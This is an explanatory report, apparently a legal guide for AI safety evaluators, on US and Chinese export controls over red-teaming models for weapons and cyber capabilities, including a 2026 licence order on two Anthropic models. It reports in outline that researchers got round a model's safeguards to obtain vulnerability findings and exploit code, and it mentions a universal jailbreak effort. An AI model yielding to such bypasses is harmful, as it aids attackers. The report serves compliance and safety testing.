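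Different rules apply if the developer sends a transcript to a partner organisation in London and the partner shares it with an employee who is a Chinese citizen. BIS calls this release to someone from a third country a deemed reexport. A foreign organisation with permission to hold the technology may share it with a regular employee from a country such as China if the organisation has effective procedures against diversion and meets one of several further conditions. One is that the host government has given the employee a security clearance. Another is that the organisation has the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and screens them for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, which include regular travel there and continuing contact with their nationals. An employee who visits family in China every year might fail that screening, because BIS presumes that substantive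 contacts create a risk of diversion.

This relief covers only releases by organisations outside the United States, so the San Francisco developer cannot use it for its own engineer. A London institute could lawfully show its Chinese employee a transcript that the developer would need a licence to show to a Chinese employee in the United States.

### How the rule gets in the way of safety testing

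Bloomfield and colleagues argue that rules against the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger, because they obstruct the tests that show whether a model could help someone build one. Because a first licence can take longer than the tests themselves, they say, a company has three choices, all bad:

1. It can delay the model's release while competitors continue.
2. It can restrict testing to US citizens and accept a weaker evaluation.
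3. It can go ahead without a licence and risk civil and criminal penalties.

One round of testing may need several authorisations, because it can involve people of different nationalities and material regulated by two agencies. Repairing the weaknesses that testers find can cause further delay, because the engineers need to see the transcripts. Developers also rely on outside specialists. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting, Nemesys Insights and the British government's AI institute, and point to a paper in *Science* in which researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain exposed and helped to patch a weakness in the screening of DNA orders.

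The argument is weakest for the nationalities it begins with, Canadian, British and EU citizens. Their countries belong to the Australia Group, so most pathogen technology can go to them without a licence, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. The second choice is also less severe than it sounds, because a company can avoid deemed exports and still include green-card holders and refugees as well as citizens. Both agencies issue authorisations that last several years, so a company with a stable team can apply before it has a model to test.

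The delay is a more serious problem for ricin and saxitoxin, for anything under the ITAR, and for specialists from countries outside the Australia Group. It is also hard to avoid when a test turns up something unexpected and the company wants an outside expert within days. An authorisation for named people and specified information is of little use if it does not name the right expert. These cases are probably a minority, but they include the transcripts for which a second opinion would be most valuable.

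Bloomfield and colleagues also offer a counterargument to their own case: a developer could be liable for what a public model tells foreign users, so it has a reason to test the model before releasing it. Civil liability doesn't require fault, so a company can't protect itself by not testing.

That incentive works only if companies expect BIS to penalise them for a model's answers, and without guidance they may not expect this. Criminal liability requires wilfulness, so a company that finds a dangerous capability and releases the model anyway may be more exposed to prosecution than one that never tested. A sensible company would still test, but its lawyers might want the testers to write less down. Clear permission for testing would remove much of this conflict without reducing the developer's responsibility for the model's answers to the public.

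### OpenAI's request for a general authorisation

In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed that BIS and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls grant general authorisations for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work, or confirm that such work needs no authorisation (Lehane, 2025). The request covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "and other sensitive domains". Its stated aim was to let companies test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licensing process.

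The submission does not say who would do the vetting or which nationalities would qualify, and it gives no example of a test that licensing had delayed. The request comes from a company seeking lighter regulation, in a document mostly about energy and manufacturing. It is better evidence that OpenAI's lawyers saw a risk than that testing had suffered.

It is unclear whether either agency has answered. Five weeks after the submission, Bloomfield and colleagues were still calling for guidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a long rule on AI chips in November 2026, but its summary mentions no authorisation for safety testing. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, which makes an informal assurance less likely too. A company should therefore plan as if no general authorisation exists and, if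 its tests depend on one, ask both agencies directly.

### Americans who assist weapons programmes

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts US persons from helping weapons programmes, even if they export nothing. A US person needs a licence to perform any service they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Similar restrictions cover chemical weapons, nuclear explosives and missiles, though some apply only to certain countries.

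Under section 744.6, "US person" includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies wherever they are, and anyone physically in the United States. As long as the British virologist and the Chinese engineer are working in San Francisco, they are US persons under that section, even though they are foreign persons under the deemed-export rule. The American lead remains bound by section 744.6 when visiting Beijing.

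Because this section concerns help rather than information, the exclusions for published information and fundamental research do not settle whether someone has violated it. A person who advises a foreign weapons laboratory could violate it even if they use only library books.

Good-faith testers worry because their work resembles the forbidden activity. A red team tries to get a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon, then tries to improve the answer. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that researchers could think this assists in the "design" of a weapon and puts them at risk of prison. "May assist" is a low threshold, and under the EAR, being aware that something is highly probable can count as knowing it.

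Even so, a test inside one company is probably less risky than the worry suggests. The section is aimed at help for a weapons programme, and a transcript that goes only to the safety team doesn't help one. The risk increases when the team passes its elicitation techniques to someone else. If an evaluator teaches them to an institute that works for a foreign military, and has good reason to think the institute will use them for weapons research, the evaluator's own safety purpose would be a poor defence. Before collaborating, the evaluator should record what the partner does, who funds it and what it wants the material for.

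BIS's November 2026 chip rule also amended Part 744, but its summary mentions no change to deemed exports or to section 744.6.

### Compliance tools, from screening to licences

A company can start by finding out who on the team is a foreign person. For the EAR it needs each foreign colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and for the ITAR it needs every citizenship, past and present. It should collect this only when assigning people to controlled work. American immigration law forbids many kinds of hiring discrimination based on citizenship, and export rules do not justify demanding more than they require. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims about export-compliance checks that made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport.

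A technology control plan is a written set of rules for keeping controlled information from people not authorised to receive it. Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use such plans. Just Security recommends that AI developers log all use of internal models, screen personnel, secure digital and physical access, train staff in export rules and audit regularly.

On the San Francisco team, the American lead might run the tests on listed pathogens either alone or with a colleague who has a green card. The answers would go into an encrypted folder that only those two can open. A reviewer who knows the control list would divide each transcript into parts and label them before the other members get access. The Chinese engineer would use a version of the model that refuses questions on listed subjects. If the model answers one anyway, the engineer would stop and report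 it, and would not paste the answer into a group chat to ask whether it is controlled.

A technology control plan helps prevent releases that would need a licence, but it does not authorise them. If an unlicensed release occurs anyway, the plan is evidence that the company took care, which may reduce a civil penalty but will not necessarily prevent one. Reviewing transcripts also takes expert time, so a small nonprofit may find it cheaper to leave listed organisms out of its tests.

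Once the company knows who needs access to what, it can check whether Australia Group treatment already covers the release. It will cover most listed pathogens if the colleague is British or Canadian. The company should record the person's nationality, the list entry and the date, because the treatment depends on all three.

Licence Exception GOV may also apply. It allows exports of controlled technology to a foreign ministry or agency, or an international organisation, that is working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence. The recipient must use the technology for official purposes. A British government institute might qualify when taking part in a joint biodefence test, but a British contractor on a developer's payroll would not.

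If no exception applies, the company can seek a multiyear licence from BIS or the Directorate to avoid applying separately for every transcript. The application should describe the tests broadly enough to cover future results, but an agency may be reluctant to approve the release of information that the applicant cannot yet describe. A BIS licence is legally possible for the Chinese engineer, though applications for China face stricter review, and the engineer would still be unable to receive the ITAR-controlled material.

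### The proposed safe harbours

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that BIS and the Directorate first publish guidance on biological evaluations. The guidance would explain which licences to use, promise decisions on evaluation requests within a fixed time, and confirm that good-faith tests do not need a licence under section 744.6. The agencies would then create safe harbours, which are standing permissions for approved organisations that meet set conditions, through a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. The conditions might include limits on which countries' citizens can take part, staff screening, biosecurity rules for the organisation, and regular audits. Organisations would also have to keep their evaluation records for the government to inspect. Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests would receive similar treatment, because developers usually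 run them at the same time.

OpenAI's request is broader and vaguer. It would cover other sensitive fields and accept "vetted personnel" without naming safe countries. The narrower proposal is more likely to satisfy officials whose job is to prevent the spread of weapons, because it specifies who would receive the information and lets them check afterwards.

The proposal has two drawbacks. Its record-keeping requirement would leave each approved organisation with an archive of a model's most dangerous answers, which would attract thieves. Its safe harbour would also almost certainly exclude Chinese citizens, because it is limited to citizens of "low-risk jurisdictions". The proposal would help American developers work with British and Canadian experts, but would do little for cooperation with Chinese experts, even those working in California.

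### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked with a small Knoxville company on an Air Force contract to improve the flight of military drones. Two of his graduate students on the project were foreign nationals, one Chinese and one Iranian. The ITAR covered the contract's data, so both students needed authorisation to see it.

The project had something like a simple technology control plan. An American student was to handle the controlled data at the company, while the Chinese student worked on the rest at the university. The separation failed because the two halves depended on each other, and the Chinese student received controlled reports. In 2006 Roth also travelled to China with project data on his computer, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the work was subject to export rules. While there,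 he had a paper containing project data sent to him through a Chinese professor's email account.

A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy and of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, among other charges. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, Roth argued that the prosecution should have had to prove he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Roth* (2011), holding that the prosecution only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

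Few evaluators will face facts as clear as those in Roth's case. His military contract made the restrictions explicit, while a red team may honestly disagree about whether a model's answer is technical data. The failed separation is the closer parallel, because evaluators who divide a test between American and foreign colleagues will also want to compare results every week, and a combined report can undo the division. Under the ruling on knowledge, uncertainty about the exact control list category will not be much of a defence for an evaluator who shares a transcript after a compliance officer has said that doing so would be illegal.

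## The June 2026 licence order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its AI models. The order followed a test of model safeguards. It depended only on who was using the models, unlike the rules covered so far, which depend on what a transcript or file contains. It lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

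### The bypass, the letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

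After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Its main demand was that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

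The licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States. Americans could still lawfully have used both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

The administration blames Anthropic's response as much as the bypass. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

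In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration.

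If those results are right, foreign attackers could still get elsewhere most of what the order kept from them. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since the finding could have been minor even if Anthropic handled the government's concerns badly. Anthropic did not respond in either of its statements to Sacks's claim that it refused to act.

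### The partial release and the lifting of the order

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these partners were more than 100 US institutions. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

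| Period | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | A few Glasswing partners | The public worldwide |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Listed US institutions and Anthropic, including their foreign employees | No customers |
| From 1 July | A set of US organisations, with others to follow | The public worldwide |

The exemption of 26 June depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. Its wording, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, covered the listed entities "and their foreign national employees". A Chinese citizen employed by a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a British official in London could not. Outside evaluators on contract to a listed company might not have qualified, because the wording mentioned only employees.

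### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without a published rule or public comment. BIS had previously used such letters for chip exports, including Nvidia's to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

1. **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR (15 CFR 744.22).** BIS may tell a person that an export needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.
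2. **Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code.** This part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the EAR's parent statute, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

The first ground concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners everywhere, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

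The second ground raises a procedural problem. Four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, later said that "is informed" letters need no interagency review. That may be true of letters under section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce satisfied section 4817.

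Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set technical thresholds for all developers in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. This would be more transparent, because evaluators could check whether a model was covered, which they cannot do when the only notice is a private letter. BIS could not easily have used 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights, because the order concerned use of the models.

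### Whether a prompt to a hosted model leads to an export

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. When someone in London sends it a prompt, the model stays on those servers and only an answer comes back. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might claim to control: the model's weights, access to the running model, and its outputs.

Weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

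The argument against controlling access relies on BIS's treatment of cloud computing. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill, still pending in June, suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access concerns advanced chips, so it does not appear to settle the question for prompts.

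Harvard Law Review also compares using a hosted model to receiving compiled object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from it, and a hosted model's user receives even less than object code. However, the exclusion covers only releases inside the United States, and sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. The cloud opinions are therefore the better argument for the user in London.

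Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal the model itself. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds that the possibility of extracting something is no more a release here than it is with object code. That argument is convincing for ordinary users but less reassuring for evaluators, who may send thousands of prompts and keep every answer, creating an archive that could look much like distillation data.

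An argument based on the models' outputs avoids the difficulty over "release", since the user plainly receives the answer, and some answers may be controlled technology. But Lutnick's order named the models and identified no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make. Most answers would not concern anything on the control list. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, a claim that Anthropic disputed.

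Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, because Fable 5 was widely available. This argument looks weak, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy or pass one on.

Another agency might have tried to issue the order under sanctions law. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. However, the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review considers it a weaker basis for the order than the EAR.

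Overall, the critics have the better reading of the existing rules, which is that access to a hosted model is not an export, although some of its answers may be. This did not help anyone who needed the models in June, because Anthropic complied within hours despite its objections. Another developer facing criminal penalties would probably do the same.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

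Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint alleged the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion also argued that the model and its outputs were informational materials.

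Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The dispute over access therefore remains open, and another short order could also end before a judge considers it.

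The four House members, two Democrats and two Republicans, had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked him to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order and to say who had prepared them. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade Commerce to lift the restriction. Evaluators would need the same answers to predict the next order.

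Kessler partly explained the order at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

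### CAISI and the executive order on pre-release review

Kessler's answer implies that BIS consults CAISI's assessments when it decides whether to restrict a model. CAISI's contribution to the June order is less clear, because S&P Global does not report him describing any CAISI test of Fable 5 before Lutnick sent the letter. The evidence about the lifting of the order is better. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's own summary of a favourable assessment, but it suggests that CAISI's tests helped end the restriction.

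An evaluator who gives CAISI a finding is thus giving it to the department that can restrict the model. A team that works with foreign partners should expect that its report could affect those partners' access to the model, but this is no reason to withhold a serious finding from CAISI.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the review of advanced models. Under the order, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing.

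Kessler's testimony makes the scheme look less voluntary. According to S&P Global, he said companies now know that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer does not take part. Early testing does not protect a developer from an order either. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and Commerce still restricted the model three days after release.

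The government can also get similar results by asking. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic has promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, computing power for government testing and prompt notice of significant bypasses. CAISI and other American agencies should therefore learn more about new models, but those commitments do not guarantee access for foreign testers.

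### How the order affected foreign government testers

A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister confirmed that the models were now unavailable worldwide but did not specifically address AISI's access. AISI almost certainly lost access, since Lutnick made no exception for allied governments and Anthropic removed access for all users.

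Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Stack that AISI could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses while the ban lasted. AISI had relevant knowledge, since its red-team lead had announced "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" on 9 June, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked capabilities. It is unclear whether that announcement influenced the order.

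British officials asked for an exemption and were told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The partial release did not help them either, because all the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House. CAISI, meanwhile, was able to test the new safeguards before the order ended.

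The order's effect on ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is harder to establish. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to give ENISA access to Mythos. The Next Web later listed ENISA and NATO among the organisations that lost access without notice, but also reported that Anthropic was still in talks with ENISA days before the order. ENISA may therefore have lost a promised place in the programme before it had working access.

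Foreign testers' access remained uncertain after June. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI for pre-release testing, though similar American organisations received it. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites a report that the White House had told American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials. The White House reversed the decision in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. Butcher mentions no licence requirement, so an informal instruction may have been enough to exclude AISI, one of the most experienced government testers.

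### Planning an evaluation around a possible order

Amazon's finding set off events that ended access for Anthropic's customers and many testers. Other companies may conclude that they should not share such findings. But the administration says it issued the order because Anthropic did not act on the warning, so staying silent could make matters worse if officials learn of a bypass another way. A better precaution is to tell the developer promptly, agree on when to inform the government, and record what the developer does.

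The report should also show how the result compares with what other public models can do, since much of the June dispute turned on that comparison. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a severity scale for bypasses, with four measures:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
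- how easily others could find it.

Developers benefit from low scores, so an evaluator may want to use the measures without accepting the developer's own rating. Reporting all four would still give officials more information than saying only that the safeguards failed.

Lutnick's licence requirement named the models but didn't mention records of earlier tests, so an evaluator who already had scores or transcripts could apparently still share them under the ordinary rules. Evaluators therefore have reason to save complete records during a test, since they may not be able to repeat it. A team with foreign members can also agree beforehand which American colleague would finish the work if the others lost access. That colleague could run a foreign partner's questions and return only the scores, which would be easier to defend than lending the partner a login, but a broadly worded letter might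 still require the developer's approval.

"Is informed" letters are confidential, so an evaluator cannot rule one out by searching public sources. Before giving a foreign colleague access to a restricted model, the evaluator should ask the developer in writing whether any special licence requirement applies. Such a letter is addressed to the developer, but an evaluator who helps a foreigner get round it could be liable for aiding a violation, and the *Federal Express* decision suggests that ignorance may be no defence to a civil penalty.

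A future order might shut a model down for only some users. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If developers can sort users that way, an order could cut off the foreign members of a testing team while the Americans keep working.

Semafor reports that US officials worried Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An evaluator who wants early access to American models and collaborates with a Chinese institute should expect questions about the collaboration, even if everything exchanged is EAR99. Separate staff, accounts and storage for the two projects would make those questions easier to answer.

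## Checking China's technology export rules

When a Chinese evaluator answers an American colleague's email with a transcript or test software, the reply is an export from China, so Chinese law determines whether it may be sent. The American's email was an import, which China's export rules do not cover. Those rules had little to do with AI models until 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. A duty to register exports of those technologies took effect the same day.

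### The catalogue and the Export Control Law

JETRO's *中国の経済安全保障に関する制度情報* (2026), an overview from Japan's trade-promotion agency, explains that China's two export regimes rest on different laws. The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export is part of the general trade system, under the Foreign Trade Law and the Technology Import and Export Regulations. The Export Control Law of 2020 governs a separate system of security export controls.

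The catalogue dates from 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization. Open trade became the principle, and China listed the technologies it wanted to hold back. According to CISTEC's *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* (2023), a briefing from a Japanese trade-control body, the catalogue originally covered civilian technology with no connection to security, but a 2020 revision added many advanced technologies that are connected to it. The export-control system governs dual-use technologies instead, under the announcement that introduced MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023). CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 version, describes the catalogue and China's two dual-use lists as the three major documents on controlled items.

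Nobody may export a technology in the prohibited part of the catalogue. For the restricted part, the Technology Import and Export Regulations require two steps. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, which the authorities have 30 working days to grant or refuse. The exporter may negotiate in substance with the foreign party and sign a contract only after receiving the letter, and then submits the signed contract to get the licence. Researchers seldom think of a planned exchange as a contract negotiation, but a Chinese institute breaks these rules if it settles the terms for handing over restricted software before it has the letter.

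The Export Control Law covers a wider range of items, which can be goods, technology or services and include related technical data. Like the American rules, it has a catch-all that requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or should know, that the item might endanger national security or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. Exporting a controlled item without a licence can lead to a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan even if the exporter earns nothing from it.

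| | Export catalogue | Export Control Law |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Listed civilian technology | Dual-use, military and nuclear items |
| Data | Matter only if they convey a listed technology | Technical data on a controlled item are themselves controlled |
| Services | A technical service can be a way of transferring technology | A service can itself be a controlled item |
| What counts as export | A transfer from inside China to outside through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation | A transfer out of China, or supply by a Chinese citizen or organisation to a foreign one |
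| Showing it to a foreigner in Beijing | No express rule | Can be an export |

Only the Export Control Law has an equivalent of the deemed export. If a researcher at a Beijing institute shows an American visitor an unpublished technique on a screen, and the technique is on the dual-use list, the researcher has supplied it to a foreign individual and needs a licence. If the technique is only in the catalogue, nothing has left China yet. But the visitor will take notes home, so the difference helps the institute little.

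The Chinese rule also depends on who supplies the item, whereas the American one depends on who receives it. As worded, the Chinese rule covers a Chinese citizen working in San Francisco who gives a controlled item to an American colleague, even though the item never crosses a border. MOFCOM made this explicit for rare-earth technology in its decision *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), which defines exporters to include all Chinese citizens and everyone in China. The data it controls ranges from design drawings to simulation data. CISTEC's *中国によるレアアースを含む重要鉱物資源等に関する輸出管理規制の強化* (2025) describes the decision as a deemed-export control with reach beyond China's borders. China suspended the decision for a year in November 2025, so a rare-earth company would need to check whether it applies again. For evaluators, the decision matters mainly as an example of the controls MOFCOM could impose on AI.

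The State Council, China's cabinet, has since added its own rules. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's August bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), describes them as a key change that extends the reach of export control. A Chinese partner whose material concerns weapons, pathogens or nuclear technology should have a lawyer read those rules together with the dual-use list. For an ordinary coding or reasoning test, the catalogue is the more likely obstacle.

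### The AI entries of 2020

The 2020 revision, published as *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》调整内容* (2020), covers technologies from silkworm breeding to satellite encryption. Its entry numbers end in J for prohibited technologies and X for restricted ones, which still helps in reading the catalogue. Additions to the restricted part included personalised recommendation based on data analysis, speech-recognition interfaces, and the automatic marking of spoken answers and essays. The addition of personalised recommendation drew attention because ByteDance was then under American pressure to sell TikTok.

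Automatic marking is the only older item that resembles evaluation work, since many AI tests use software to grade free-text answers. The item was written for school examinations, and later revisions have changed the catalogue considerably. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *因时而变* that the 2023 revision cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, and that the deletions and narrower wording were good news for AI companies. A Chinese team whose main product is a grading system should still read the current entry on information processing before sending the software abroad.

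### What the October 2026 draft would control

TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cited a July Financial Times report that MOFCOM was consulting large AI and chip companies about such controls. The two ministries later published the draft in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

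Comments on the draft catalogue closed on 15 November. Coverage up to late October describes only the draft, but a final version could take effect on the day the ministries publish it, as the 2023 version did. Registration is enough until the final version takes effect, but a licence may be necessary afterwards, so a Chinese sender should check MOFCOM's website on the day of the transfer.

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article, gives the technical criteria in the announcement's annex. The table combines them with details from official briefings.

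| Subject | Export prohibited | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models that provide services after training on China's core data | Models that do so after training on important data; core technology of models that pass any one of three thresholds |
| Agents | High-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that meet numerical tests of planning, teamwork or tool use |
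| Cyber capability | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted vulnerability finding |
| Hardware | None reported | AI chip design; fast interconnections for large computing clusters |

The Data Security Law treats core data and important data as separate classes, with stricter rules for core data. A model trained on either is covered, regardless of its size.

The draft's three thresholds for large models are 10^26 floating-point operations, 2 trillion parameters, and a place in the global top ten for capability. BIS used the same figure for operations in 4E091, its entry for model weights, but deleted that entry a month after China proposed its own. If the draft becomes law unchanged, China's list will therefore be stricter about AI models than the American one.

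Rong applies the thresholds to specific Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is under the limit, but it ranks in the top ten. An exemption for public technology applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro because DeepSeek has published its full weights under a permissive licence. The exemption also covers the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

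### When a test result decides whether a model is controlled

A developer can tell from its own records how many parameters its model has, but not whether the model is among the ten best in the world. That depends on somebody's evaluation and on what competitors have released, so a model could fall from ninth in October to twelfth by December even if nobody changed it. The criterion, as Rong reports it, does not specify which ranking to use, and a ranking based on mathematics problems will not produce the same ten models as one based on users' preferences.

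The restricted entry for agents, numbered 266505X, depends on test results even more directly. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often with software tools. Any one of the following is enough to bring its technology under the entry:

- **planning:** it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the subtasks
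- **teamwork:** at least 60 agents can work at once, in no more than twice the time a single agent needs, with 85% consistency
- **tool use:** it can call at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90% of the time, and succeed 90% of the time when combining three or more.

A further set of criteria applies only if an agent meets all of them together.

These percentages mean little unless the test is specified. An agent might complete 95% of subtasks when booking a trip but only 60% when repairing a large program. Scores also depend on elicitation, since an evaluator who finds a better prompt could raise an agent's score from 88% to 91% and put it over the threshold. Until the ministries name a test, a developer can choose one on which its product scores below the threshold.

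This gives a developer with a closed model near the threshold a reason to refuse outside testing, or to prefer that nobody publish the results. The strength of that reason depends on the company, because a high ranking helps sell a product and the control does not apply to developers who publish their weights. But an American evaluator who ranks Chinese models should know that the rankings could be used in a licensing decision in Beijing, and should record the model version, date and settings for each score.

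### Using a Chinese model without receiving its technology

A foreign evaluator can test most Chinese models over the internet without this counting as an export from China. MOFCOM's spokesperson says the rule depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The spokesperson says that access through a programming interface (API), an app, a web page or a subscription service does not count as an export, and neither does a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device.

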